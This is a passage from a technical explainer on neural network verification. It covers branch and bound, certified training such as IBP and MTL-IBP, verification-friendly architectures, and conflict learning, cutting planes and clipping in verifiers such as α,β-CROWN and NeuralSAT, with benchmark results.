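Only the radii between 0.5 and 0.75 need a split, and they lie just below the radius where the answer changes from "holds" to "violated". At much smaller radii, the margin is large enough for loose bounds to suffice, and at much larger radii, there are many counterexamples. Bunel and colleagues also found that difficulty peaks at small margins when they varied the threshold instead of the radius.

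In a large network, the difficult range can be wide because the relaxation's error grows with the number of unstable neurons, and removing that error may take many splits. The range can also extend above the critical radius, where counterexamples exist but are rare. Its position depends on the image, so two photographs verified with the same ε can take very different times if ε is well below the critical radius of one and just below that of the other.

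Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used three incomplete verifiers to measure how the time for a single successful bound computation depends on the width δ of the range being checked. The time was nearly constant for small networks or narrow ranges. Once the range was wide enough to trigger extra refinement of the bounds, the time grew approximately as e^(βδ), where β depends on the network and the image.

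This gives a best size for the parts when there is one free variable. Cutting a range of width D into parts of width δ requires D/δ computations that each take e^(βδ) units of time, and the total time is lowest at δ = 1/β. If D = 1 and β = 10, the best choice is ten parts, which take 10e units in total, or about 27. A single computation on the whole range would take e^10 units, or about 22,000, and its bounds might still be too loose to prove anything.

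Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen built this trade-off into VeeP, a program that estimates β as it goes, along with the widest part that the bounds can still prove. They compared the widths it could prove with the largest provable width, under a limit of 90 minutes:

| How the range is cut | Share of the largest provable width | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| VeeP's predictions | 96% | 29 minutes |
| Halve whatever fails | 74% | 54 minutes |
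| Equal parts | 73% | 62 minutes |

Much of the time that halving wastes is spent trying to verify parts that are still too wide. VeeP isn't strictly complete, because it treats a very narrow part as containing a counterexample if the bounds still fail.

### What does the output have to satisfy?

Robustness of an image classifier is a conjunction (a list of conditions joined by "and"), because the correct class must score higher than every other class. A verifier can check the other classes separately and skip those that the bounds rule out. The class whose score is closest to the correct one usually takes the longest to check. If any comparison fails, the verifier can stop, because one counterexample is enough to violate the specification.

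A disjunction, which requires at least one of several conditions to be true, is less convenient. For example, the head-on rule for ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. At every input, at least one of the other four scores must be lower, but which one can vary between inputs. Proving the conditions one at a time may therefore fail even though the rule holds.

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1, and the specification requires at least one of a = 0.2 + x and b = 0.2 − x to be positive. Neither is positive over the whole range, since a is negative at x = −1 and b is negative at x = 1. But a + b is always 0.4, so a and b can't both be zero or less. A verifier that uses linear programming can impose a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0 together and find the contradiction without splitting the range. A verifier that bounds only one expression at a time has to split the range, for example at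 x = 0, or find a useful combination such as a + b.

A verifier can also turn a disjunction into an ordinary threshold by adding neurons, since the larger of a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b). König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) note in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that most verification tasks can be translated into the usual kind of robustness question. A complicated output condition is therefore rarely impossible to check, but the added neurons may be unstable and need splitting.

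### Comparing two runs of the same network

Some specifications compare the network's outputs on two inputs. Monotonicity requires that raising one input, such as an applicant's income, never lowers the output, such as a credit score. Global robustness requires that any two inputs within ε of each other produce outputs within δ, across a whole region instead of around one image. To check such a specification, a verifier typically combines two copies of the network into one, which doubles the number of inputs and neurons.

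Besides the doubling, a verifier that relaxes the copies separately loses the information that they are the same network. In the three-neuron example with r = 1, suppose both copies receive the input (0, 0). The triangle relaxation lets h₂ take any value from 0 to 1 there, so each copy's output can be anywhere from 2 to 3. The relaxed outputs can then differ by 1, although two copies with the same input must produce the same output.

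This is particularly awkward for monotonicity, because the two outputs are equal whenever the inputs are, and the margin is then exactly zero. Bounding slopes is often easier. In the example, h₁ contributes a slope of 1 in x₁, and −h₂ contributes either 0 or −1, so the total slope in x₁ lies between 0 and 1. The slope in x₂ lies between 1 and 2. Neither slope is negative, so the verifier has proved without a split that the output never falls when an input rises.

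SABRE handles global robustness by tracking the difference between the copies at each neuron. Δz is the difference between the two inputs to a neuron, and Δh is the difference between its two outputs. Δh lies between 0 and Δz if Δz is positive, and between Δz and 0 if Δz is negative. When both copies receive the same input, Δz and Δh are both 0, which removes the error in the example. SABRE splits on the sign of Δz instead of on a neuron's phase in one copy.

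The tradeoff is that SABRE is incomplete, so it may fail to prove a rule that holds, however long it runs. Even when Δz is known to be 0.1, Δh can be anywhere from 0 (both copies inactive) to 0.1 (both active), and splitting on signs can't remove this uncertainty.

The test set contained 817 instances from ACAS Xu and four image classifiers, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. The bounds from an earlier program, RaVeN, were enough to solve 115. Of the rest, SABRE solved 204, and two versions that split individual neurons solved 93 and 98. RaVeN and SABRE left about 61% of the instances unsolved, even though the largest network had fewer than 10,000 neurons.

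SABRE did worse than the other versions on the CIFAR-10 network, partly because of the size of the allowed changes. When the two images could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel, SABRE solved five instances and splitting individual neurons solved 16. At 3/256, SABRE solved eight and the others solved four each. The versions that split individual neurons solved fewer instances than at 1/256 despite a time limit four times as long. The researchers suggest that splitting on differences gains little when the differences are small and many neurons are unstable.

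### Fixing neurons instead of inputs

A specification can also define its region by which neurons are active or inactive. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses patterns that mark each neuron as active, inactive or free. The region contains every input for which the neurons that aren't free match the pattern, and the specification requires the network to give all of these inputs the same class.

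The verifier doesn't have to split marked neurons. If the pattern marks all of them, the verifier only has to solve linear programs. In the three-neuron example, marking h₂ as inactive restricts the region to x₁ ≤ x₂, where y is linear. Unmarking a neuron enlarges the region but makes the instance harder, and if too many are unmarked, the specification is no longer true.

Geng and colleagues look for patterns with as few marked neurons as possible. Their basic method starts from a pattern that the training examples of one class share. It frees one neuron at a time, uses the verifier Marabou to check whether the specification still holds, and marks the neuron again if Marabou can't prove that it does. A faster version, which frees neurons in random groups, needed 5% as many calls to Marabou but ended with about 1.1 times as many marked neurons.

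They illustrate the gain on a head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, using the set of inputs for which the network advises a weak left turn:

| Specification | Share of the set covered |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three reference inputs | 4.2% |
| Pattern shared by the three inputs | 10.6% |
| Pattern learned from the whole set | 26.4% |
| The same pattern with neurons freed | 32.4% |

Such a guarantee is broader than one for a box but harder to interpret. It can cover two images that look nothing alike, provided that the marked neurons respond to both in the same way. An engineer can quickly check whether an image is covered by running the network and reading off the phases, but can't state the region in feet, degrees or brightness levels, or easily tell which situations it leaves out. If a covered image has a neighbour outside the pattern, the proof doesn't rule out that a tiny change to the image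 alters the prediction. The proof also only establishes which class the network chooses, so if the pattern includes images of something else, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies them.

Marking neurons hasn't made large networks verifiable so far. Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied, because no verifier could handle the network. The estimated patterns covered about 40% of the training images in each of five classes. When they attacked the covered images, none of the misclassified images they generated matched the pattern of the original class. This is encouraging, but it comes from testing two known attacks and is not a proof.

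### Why counterexamples are usually quicker to find than proofs

A single input is enough to show that a specification is violated. A verifier usually looks for one with an attack, which starts from an input, computes how the output changes with each input value, and adjusts the input step by step towards a violation. König and colleagues describe branch and bound as using attacks for upper bounds on the minimum and relaxations for lower bounds. If the specification is violated, a successful attack ends the search immediately, however loose the relaxation is. If it holds, every attack fails, and the verifier must find a bound that rules out a violation for each case in the tree.

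The attack is easier the further the specification is from holding. In the example with the threshold of 1.5, counterexamples fill 13% of the region at r = 1, 3% at r = 0.8 and 0.7% at r = 0.76. Even random guessing would soon find one here, and an attack that follows the slopes needs only a few steps. Counterexamples also seem easy to find for trained networks, since the minimal verifier in the 2026 contest came much closer to the winner on counterexamples than on proofs.

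An attack is not guaranteed to succeed quickly. In the network built from three teams, an input that produces the full output must lie on a narrow spike in every direction. If each input ranges from 0 to 22, a random point lies on a spike for all three teams about once in 85,000 tries, and it must also lie on the spikes for acquaintances. The output is flat away from the spikes, so an attack has no slope to follow there. With more teams and larger numbers, the chance that a random point lies on every spike soon becomes negligible.

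A failed attack doesn't show that the specification holds. The verifier has to start on the proof without knowing whether one exists, and an instance with a few hard-to-find counterexamples can take as long as a difficult proof.

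## Can a network be trained or built to be easy to verify?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which usually measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. A developer who plans to verify the network can add a term to the loss that grows when the network is hard to verify, so that training reduces this difficulty too. The developer can also choose an architecture for which some verification questions are provably easy to answer. Both approaches have a drawback, usually lower accuracy.

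### Training neurons to be stable

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They first ran MIPVerify on a small, adversarially trained digit classifier, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.1. Even with an hour per image, the verifier proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 images.

Their first remedy was to add the sum of the absolute values of all weights to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero, and then delete the small weights that remained. This leaves fewer terms in each linear program. Smaller weights should also narrow the range of each neuron's input z, although the method does not target unstable neurons directly. The later rows of the table use all the test images and a limit of two minutes per image.

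| Training | Correct | Proven robust | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| With a penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| Small weights also deleted | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| Some ReLUs also removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The network lost about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy, and verification became several hundred times faster.

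Xiao and colleagues then added a term for stability. If the bounds on a neuron's input are l and u, the product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. The term is

−tanh(1 + l·u),

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. A neuron whose input ranges from 1 to 5 contributes almost −1, and one whose input ranges from −2 to 2 contributes almost +1. Training can't count unstable neurons directly, because the count doesn't respond to small changes in the weights, but it can follow the slope of this term.

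The term is steepest where l·u = −1. When l = −2 and u = 2, it is about a hundredth as steep, so it mostly affects neurons that are already fairly close to being stable.

The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat at every training step. Interval bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable but never the reverse, so the term penalises every unstable neuron, but also many stable ones. In the third layer of the digit classifiers, plain interval bounds overcounted the unstable neurons by 128.5%, and a tighter version overcounted them by less than 36.8%.

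Xiao and colleagues report that the stability term made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the mean time fell to 0.49 seconds and the share of images proven robust rose to 94.33%. They also proved 45.9% of CIFAR-10's colour images robust at an ε of 2/255, and 20.3% at 8/255. They believed these were the first non-trivial results from a complete verifier on CIFAR-10, but later training methods have far surpassed them.

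### Training on interval bounds

Certified training makes the provable bound itself part of the loss. The simplest version, interval-bound training, handles each training image as follows:

1. It forms the box of all images within ε of the original.
2. It computes interval bounds through the network, which give a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
3. It assumes the worst combination, in which the correct class gets its lowest score and every other class its highest.
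4. It computes the usual loss from these scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for each end of the intervals. Developers usually start with an ε of zero and raise it gradually, because at the full ε an untrained network's intervals are too wide to be useful. If the correct class still has the highest score in step 3, the specification holds, and a verifier can prove it with a single interval computation.

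To see why this leaves few unstable neurons, consider four neurons whose inputs all have a range of width 4:

| Range of z | Phase | Width of the output range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | active | 4 |
| −1 to 3 | unstable | 3 |
| −3 to 1 | unstable | 1 |
| −5 to −1 | inactive | 0 |

The next layer multiplies these widths by the absolute values of its weights and adds the results. Wide intervals raise the loss, so training reduces weights and pushes neurons towards the inactive phase, where they pass on no uncertainty. A neuron tends to stay active only if its value improves classification enough to offset the wider intervals.

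Interval-bound training also penalises networks that are safe. Let x range from −1 to 1, and let a network compute ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1). Both neurons are active throughout, so the output is always 1. But the interval bounds are 1 to 3 for the first neuron and 0 to 2 for the second, so interval arithmetic gives the output a range of −1 to 3. Training will shrink these weights although the output never changes. A network trained this way has to avoid every computation in which large terms cancel, which restricts what a network of a given size can learn.

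De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) note in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* that networks from purely certified training need to be relatively large to do well, and that they typically gain little from a more precise verifier than the one used in training. They gain little because training has already shaped the network so that loose bounds suffice.

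### Why a mixture works better

Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack can find. This loss can't exceed the true worst-case loss over the box, and it is often lower because the attack may miss the worst input. The interval loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, often far above it. A mixture of the two losses can be closer to the true worst-case loss than either one.

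MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the loss an attack reaches and the loss interval bounds give. Suppose that for one image the attack reaches a loss of 0.3, the interval bounds give 5, and the true worst case is 0.5. With 5% of the weight on the interval loss, the average is 0.535, close to the true worst case. A small interval weight lets the network keep some of the cancelling computations for which interval bounds are loose, while its bounds stay tight enough for branch and bound to finish most proofs.

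De Palma and colleagues combined the two ideas differently. They ran the attacks on a box at least 1.6 times as wide as the one they meant to verify, so that the specification would hold with some margin. They also penalised the area of each unstable neuron's triangle, which is −l·u/2. A neuron ranging from −2 to 2 has an area of 2, while one ranging from −0.02 to 2 has an area of 0.02, so the penalty concentrates on the neurons whose relaxation is loosest. The stability term of 2018 does roughly the opposite. They switched the area penalty off for any training image on which the attack succeeded, because tight bounds don't help a verifier find a counterexample.

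On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their networks classified 78.2% of the unchanged images correctly on average, and still classified 66.4% correctly under attack. Branch and bound, with up to half an hour per image, proved 62.0% robust. For the remaining 4.4%, neither method found a proof or a counterexample.

By 2026, an MTL-IBP network had reached 83.5% accuracy, with 66.0% of inputs proven robust at 2/255, and another had reached 35.5% proven robust at 8/255. Part of the progress since 2018 comes from faster verifiers and longer time limits rather than from better training.

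The approach extends beyond ReLU networks. The 2026 verification contest includes a small image transformer whose developers added an interval loss, weighted at 0.01, to its adversarial training.

### Certified networks can still be slow to verify

Those 2026 figures come from the six provably robust classifiers in the contest benchmark described in the first section. The proposer trained them with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results in the table below, except for the last column, which adds the two before it. That sum is the largest possible share of robust images, reached only if every unfinished proof succeeded.

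| Images and ε | Width | Correct | Proven robust | Timed out | Robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
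| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

In the first two rows, the standard network looks more robust than the wide one, by 66.0% to 60.3%, but that difference may be due to the time limit rather than the networks. The wide network timed out more than twice as often, and its true share could be as high as 74.6%. The proposer argues that verification has become a bottleneck for this kind of training, because a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can finish the proofs. The time-outs alone took almost 35 days of computation.

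Verification timed out least often on the networks trained for 8/255, although their input regions are four times as wide per pixel as those in the first two rows. Training had prepared them for the wider regions. They also misclassify over 40% of the images, and misclassified images need no proof.

On the 60 instances chosen for the contest, α,β-CROWN proved 27 specifications and found 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which doesn't split, also found 11 counterexamples, but its linear bounds proved none of the specifications, even though the networks had been trained with interval bounds.

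This partly results from how developers choose the mixture. A larger interval weight would probably produce faster proofs but a less accurate network. A developer who wants the highest share of images proven robust will lower the weight until the verifier starts to time out, so developers with better verifiers have an incentive to train networks that are harder to verify.

### One architecture, three kinds of training

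Comparing networks with the same architecture isolates the effect of training, as with the two digit classifiers discussed earlier, whose verification times differed 39-fold. The CORA benchmark allows this comparison on three image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All its networks have seven layers of 250 ReLU neurons. Each collection has one network from ordinary training, one from interval-bound training and one from set-based training. Set-based training resembles interval-bound training but tracks a zonotope, a more flexible shape than a box, through the network.

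The benchmark has 180 instances with about 30 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report these totals for 2026:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| NeuralSAT | 24 | 127 | 29 |
| SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 33 |

Most instances were settled almost immediately or not at all. When α,β-CROWN found a counterexample, it usually took about 0.3 seconds, and most of its proofs took about a second. Splitting and its other refinements let it complete only four more proofs than SuperSimple.

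The contest lists its results by verifier and instance number, not by training method, so these totals don't show how much either form of certified training helped. Even totals for each method could mislead, because at least 127 of the 180 specifications are violated, and verifiers can very quickly find counterexamples for a network that fails on nearly every image. A fair comparison would count proofs and counterexamples separately and look at the time spent on proofs.

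### Easy for which verifier?

Training can make a network easy for one verifier and leave it hard for another. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment with two early certified training methods, each with its own way of computing bounds. Each way of computing bounds did much worse on networks trained with the other method.

A recent benchmark in the contest, about keeping a simulated drone stable, may be an example of training that makes a network easier to verify with a particular method. The benchmark's developers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, trained the controller with a method that uses branch and bound. α,β-CROWN and a newer program, Vibecheck, settled all 80 instances. The next best program settled nine, all by finding counterexamples. The result only suggests that the training made the difference, because the other programs may have had trouble with this network for unrelated reasons.

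The effect is also local, because the penalties apply to boxes around training images. They give no assurance about other specifications, such as one about a rotated image or one with a much larger ε. Certified training can also leave many unstable neurons, as it did in the slowest to verify of the five digit classifiers that Tjeng and colleagues compared.

### Lattice networks

Some architectures make certain questions easy whatever the weights are. The two-level lattice networks mentioned earlier are one example. With two sets of linear functions, such a network outputs

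y = max(min(a, b), min(c, d)),

where a, b, c and d are linear in the input.

Suppose the specification requires y to stay below a threshold T. A counterexample must make both a and b at least T, or both c and d at least T. The verifier can check each possibility with one linear program. With M sets it solves M linear programs, so checking this specification takes polynomial time for any number of inputs.

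If y must instead stay above T, the question is much harder. A counterexample must bring at least one of a and b, and at least one of c and d, down to T. With M sets of two functions, there are 2^M ways to choose one function from each set. With three functions per set, the question can encode 3-SAT. Each set represents a clause, and each function drops below T exactly when its literal is true (for example, when the variable's input is above ⅔, or below ⅓ for a negated variable).

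Both questions can be answered in polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed, by the same counting argument as before. With two inputs and 64 functions, the verifier checks at most 2,081 parts, and within each part every function stays on one side of T.

The contest's lattice benchmark uses random networks with two inputs and up to 64 linear functions. The largest can be described by 192 numbers, plus lists of which linear functions belong to which set. Written as an ordinary fully connected network, it has 67 million parameters, many of them zero. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each settled all 32 instances, given about ten minutes for each, without methods designed for lattices. This doesn't prove that the lattice structure helped them, because splitting the input region is practical for many networks with only two inputs.

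However, the developer has to choose the number of linear functions in advance, and an image classifier might need an enormous number of them. The polynomial bound for a fixed input dimension also doesn't help when thousands of pixels can vary.

### Input-convex networks

Some specifications are easy to verify for an input-convex network because its output is a bowl-shaped function of its input. One example is the requirement that the output stay above a threshold. A verifier can check this by minimizing the output with a linear program, which allows each unstable neuron's output h to be larger than max(0, z). No weight after the first layer is negative, so a larger h cannot lower the final output, and the relaxation gives the network's exact minimum. The verifier therefore needs one linear program and no splits, even if every neuron is unstable.

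In the three-neuron example from the first section, the relaxation was inexact only because h₂ entered the output with a minus sign. With a plus sign, the relaxation would have given the true minimum of 1 immediately.

If the output has to stay below a threshold, the verifier has to find the bowl's maximum height over the box. The maximum is always reached at a corner, but a box with d inputs has 2^d corners, and finding the right one is NP-hard in general. For instance, a network could take an input between 0 and 1 for each person in a group and add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over every pair of friends. This network is input-convex because each term equals ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ). Its maximum is the largest number of pairs of friends that can be separated by dividing the group into two teams, and finding that number is an NP-hard problem called maximum cut.

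The convexity restriction is severe for a classifier. If the network assigns an image to a class whenever its output is below a threshold, that class is a convex set. Any pixel-by-pixel blend of two images in the class must also be in the class, which isn't true of most categories of photographs. With several outputs, checking robustness means comparing two scores, and the difference between two convex functions may not be convex, so verification is no longer guaranteed to be easy.

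Simple weights alone don't make a network easy to verify. The contest includes three traffic-sign classifiers in which most or all parameters can only be 1 or −1. The best verifier found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 specifications, and no program proved that any of the other nine held.

The most developed of these restricted designs are the 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier, which also give up considerable accuracy.

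### Every continuous function has an easy network

Every continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a network that is easy to verify, so a lack of such networks does not explain the accuracy that certified training gives up. This follows from the interval universal approximation theorem, which Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved for ReLU networks in 2020 and Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended in 2022 to most other activation functions in use. For any continuous function f on the region and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a network that approximates f so well that, for every box in the region, the interval bounds on its output lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f over that box.

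The proof builds the network from horizontal slices. If f ranges from 0 to 1, for example, the range can be divided into 100 levels. For each level, a small part of the network outputs 1 where f is clearly above the level and 0 where it is clearly below. The final layer adds up these outputs and divides by 100. If f stays between 0.40 and 0.45 in some box, the parts for levels clearly below 0.40 output 1 everywhere in the box, and those for levels clearly above 0.45 output 0. Only the few remaining parts are uncertain. The interval bounds come out close to 0.40 and 0.45 because these parts all enter the sum with a plus sign, which avoids the cancellation that loosened the bounds in the earlier example.

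A verifier could settle any specification about such a network with one interval computation, as long as the margin was larger than δ. The hard part is now building the network. Each part depends on where f is above that part's level, and the construction records this on a grid that covers the input region. The grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as the coverings by safe cubes do.

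A cleverer construction can't avoid the problem in general. Suppose a program could quickly convert any ReLU network into one with accurate interval bounds. We could give it the one-hidden-layer network built from a 3-SAT formula, whose largest output is n/2 if the formula has a solution and at most n/2 − 1 otherwise. With δ = ¼, a single interval computation on the converted network would tell these cases apart, so we could solve 3-SAT quickly. Wang and colleagues also prove that estimating a network's output range, the task at the core of such a conversion, is strictly harder than any NP-complete problem, provided that NP ≠ coNP.

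Together, the theorem and the Relusplitter experiment show that networks computing the same function can be easy or hard to verify. Without changing a network's function, one can easily make it harder to verify, but reducing the difficulty can require solving the original verification problem.

These results help a developer who still controls the training much more than an auditor who must verify a finished network. The auditor could train an easier-to-verify network to imitate the original, but a proof about the imitation wouldn't cover the original, because the two may disagree on untested inputs. To transfer the proof, the auditor would have to show that the two networks' outputs stay close everywhere in the region, which is another verification problem involving the original network.

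## How do solvers reuse work within and between searches?

Someone verifying a finished network that can't be retrained can still use a verifier that avoids proving the same thing twice. Plain branch and bound treats every case separately. Once the bounds settle a case, the verifier drops it without recording why the bounds were tight enough, even though the same reason may settle other cases in the tree or in the next instance.

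### Learning from a settled case

Let three inputs each range from −1 to 1, and let a network compute y = a + b + c/10 from the neurons

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), c = ReLU(x₃).

The specification requires y to stay below 2.2. It holds, because a + b is never above 2 and c is never above 1. But the linear relaxation only shows that y is at most 3.1, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on c first, then on a, then on b:

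| c | a | b | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | not split | not split | 3.1 |
| active | active | not split | 3.1 |
| active | active | active | 2.1 |
| active | active | inactive | 2.1 |
| active | inactive | not split | 2.1 |
| inactive | not split | not split | 3 |
| inactive | active | not split | 3 |
| inactive | active | active | 2 |
| inactive | active | inactive | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | not split | 2 |

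The verifier bounds 11 cases, counting the whole instance as one. The lower half of the table repeats the upper half because c hardly affects the output.

In the third row, all three neurons are active and the bound is 2.1. The bound would still be 2.1 if c were undecided, so no counterexample can have both a and b active. Such a combination of phases is called a conflict, even though many inputs, such as (1, 0, 0), do make both neurons active. In the lower half, once the verifier has fixed a as active, the conflict forces b to be inactive, which saves two of the 11 cases.

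The saving depends on leaving c out of the conflict. Any two settled cases in a search tree differ in the phase of at least one neuron, the neuron where their paths split, so a conflict that lists every phase on its path can never come up again in the same tree.

NeuralSAT, the verifier that Duong and colleagues extended, takes conflict learning from logic solvers. It gives each neuron a true-or-false variable for its phase and repeats these steps:

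1. It picks an undecided neuron and tries a phase.
2. It looks up the stored conflicts. If the current case already contains all but one of the phases in a conflict, the remaining neuron must be in the opposite phase.
3. It computes bounds. If they rule out a counterexample, it traces back which phases led to this result and stores them as a new conflict.

In an example with four hidden neurons, fixing one of them as inactive raises the lower bound on the margin to 0.0001. This is above zero, so any counterexample must have that neuron active, and the solver can use this fact everywhere else in the search.

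VeriStable, the extended version of NeuralSAT, also sometimes restarts the search. It discards the tree but keeps the conflicts, then splits in a different order, so even long conflicts can become useful. Duong and colleagues tested this on 51 hard problems about digit classifiers, with a 15-minute limit for each. NeuralSAT solved four. Searching many cases in parallel raised this to 14, and adding restarts raised it to 17. When the program also tightened bounds to stabilise neurons, it solved 38 without restarts and 48 with them. Restarts made easier problems slower to solve because the program had to repeat part of the search. Conflict learning was on in all of these runs, so its contribution is unknown.

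### Turning conflicts into inequalities

A conflict has no effect until the verifier has fixed all but one of its neurons, but an inequality can help sooner. Let s and t be the switches of a and b in the mixed-integer program above, where 1 means active and 0 means inactive. Since both neurons have an upper limit of 2, the program includes a ≤ 2s and b ≤ 2t.

The linear relaxation lets switches take fractional values. It reaches a + b = 3 by setting both switches to ¾ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The conflict rules out s = t = 1, so the verifier can add

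s + t ≤ 1.

Now a + b ≤ 2s + 2t ≤ 2. The case with c inactive needs no further split, and the verifier bounds seven cases instead of eleven. If it applied the inequality to the whole instance again, it would get a bound of 2.1 and finish.

An inequality like this is called a cutting plane, or cut. It removes points from the relaxation but no true solutions, which here are counterexamples. General-purpose solvers for mixed-integer programs derive many kinds of cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that leading verifiers timed out on some instances that a mixed-integer solver settled fairly quickly, sometimes without branching. The verifiers couldn't use cuts that link neurons in different layers.

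GCP-CROWN adds each cut to the bound computation with a weight of zero or more. Every choice of weights gives a valid bound, so the program can search for good weights by gradient ascent. A general-purpose solver with branching switched off produces the cuts on the CPU while the GPU computes bounds for the cases. In 2022, GCP-CROWN became the first verifier to settle every instance of the Oval20 benchmark, taking under five seconds on average. On the harder Oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many instances as the winner of the 2021 contest.

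Because general-purpose solvers are too slow for this on large networks, Zhou and colleagues take their cuts from the verifier's own search, as mentioned earlier. BICCOS, their method, turns a settled case into a cut. If the case has p neurons fixed as active and some others fixed as inactive, the cut is

(sum of the active neurons' switches) − (sum of the inactive neurons' switches) ≤ p − 1.

Every pattern except the settled one satisfies this inequality. As in the example, the cut is most useful when it involves few neurons. BICCOS therefore scores each neuron on the path by its influence, drops the less influential ones, and checks that the bounds still settle the case. Before the main search, it also builds many shallow search trees only to collect cuts.

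### Cutting away what is already safe

A bound that fails to settle a case may still prove part of the region safe. In the three-neuron example from the first section, the relaxation gave y ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 + 2, which was too weak to prove that y is at least 0.5 everywhere. But it does prove this wherever x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ −3, so the solver only has to check a small triangle in the corner at (−1, −1).

The smallest box around this triangle has x₁ between −1 and 0 and x₂ between −1 and −⅔, which is a twelfth of the original region. On this box, the relaxation shows that y is at least 0.75, so the verifier is finished. Input splitting alone needed two cuts and three boxes.

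*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) adds two versions of this idea to α,β-CROWN. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box as above, using one short formula per input, and then evaluates the stored linear bounds of all neurons on the smaller box. In one network this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with ten seconds for recomputing the bounds. Complete clipping also uses the slanted line itself to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. This takes longer but excludes the safe corner that the box had to include.

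The same method works for neuron splitting. Once the verifier fixes a neuron as active, the linear upper bound on that neuron's input must be at least zero. This constraint cuts off part of the region along another line.

The table shows results on three benchmarks that α,β-CROWN handles by input splitting. LSNC covers neural controllers, and NN4Sys covers networks used in computer systems such as databases. Each time is the total over the verified instances.

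| Benchmark | Clipping | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | none | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| LSNC | relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| LSNC | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s |
| ACAS Xu | complete | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| NN4Sys | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
| NN4Sys | relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| NN4Sys | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

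Running time fell much less than the number of cases. On LSNC, complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96% but running time by only 27%, and on NN4Sys it halved the number of cases but made the verifier slower. Across the three benchmarks, clipping increased the number of verified instances by only one.

Clipping made more difference on much harder problems about control systems. Without it, α,β-CROWN could not verify a controller for a simulated quadrotor within the three-day limit. Verification took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping, which still required going through 1.1 billion cases. For a larger region, the verifier finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

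Zhou and colleagues also tested cuts and clipping together on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons. Each entry is a number of proofs, and the last column is the most that any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | Neither | BICCOS cuts | Clipping | Both | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
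| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

The combination did best on all four, but on CIFAR-100 it proved only 12 of the 49 specifications that were still open.

### Which neuron should come first?

In the example with a, b and c, splitting on c first was a mistake because neither half was easier than the whole, and the verifier had to split on a and b in both. Had it started with a, it would have bounded five cases instead of 11. Each useless split at the top of the tree doubles the work below it. If the verifier first split on ten neurons as unimportant as c, it would bound 6,143 cases. The same mistake near the bottom would affect only a few cases.

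The benefit of a split isn't known in advance, so a verifier uses a rule of thumb to choose which neuron to split. Swisa and Katz compared their learned rule with three others in Marabou. Polarity ranks neurons by how balanced their range is around zero, Pseudo-Impact by how large an effect their earlier splits had, and BaBSR by an estimate of how much splitting them would improve the bound.

The program first learned to imitate existing rules and then practised on its own. For each split, it received a penalty equal to the number of splits below it, divided by the largest possible number. Training took about two hours and used 5% of the instances. The table shows results on the rest, with time-outs counted as one hour.

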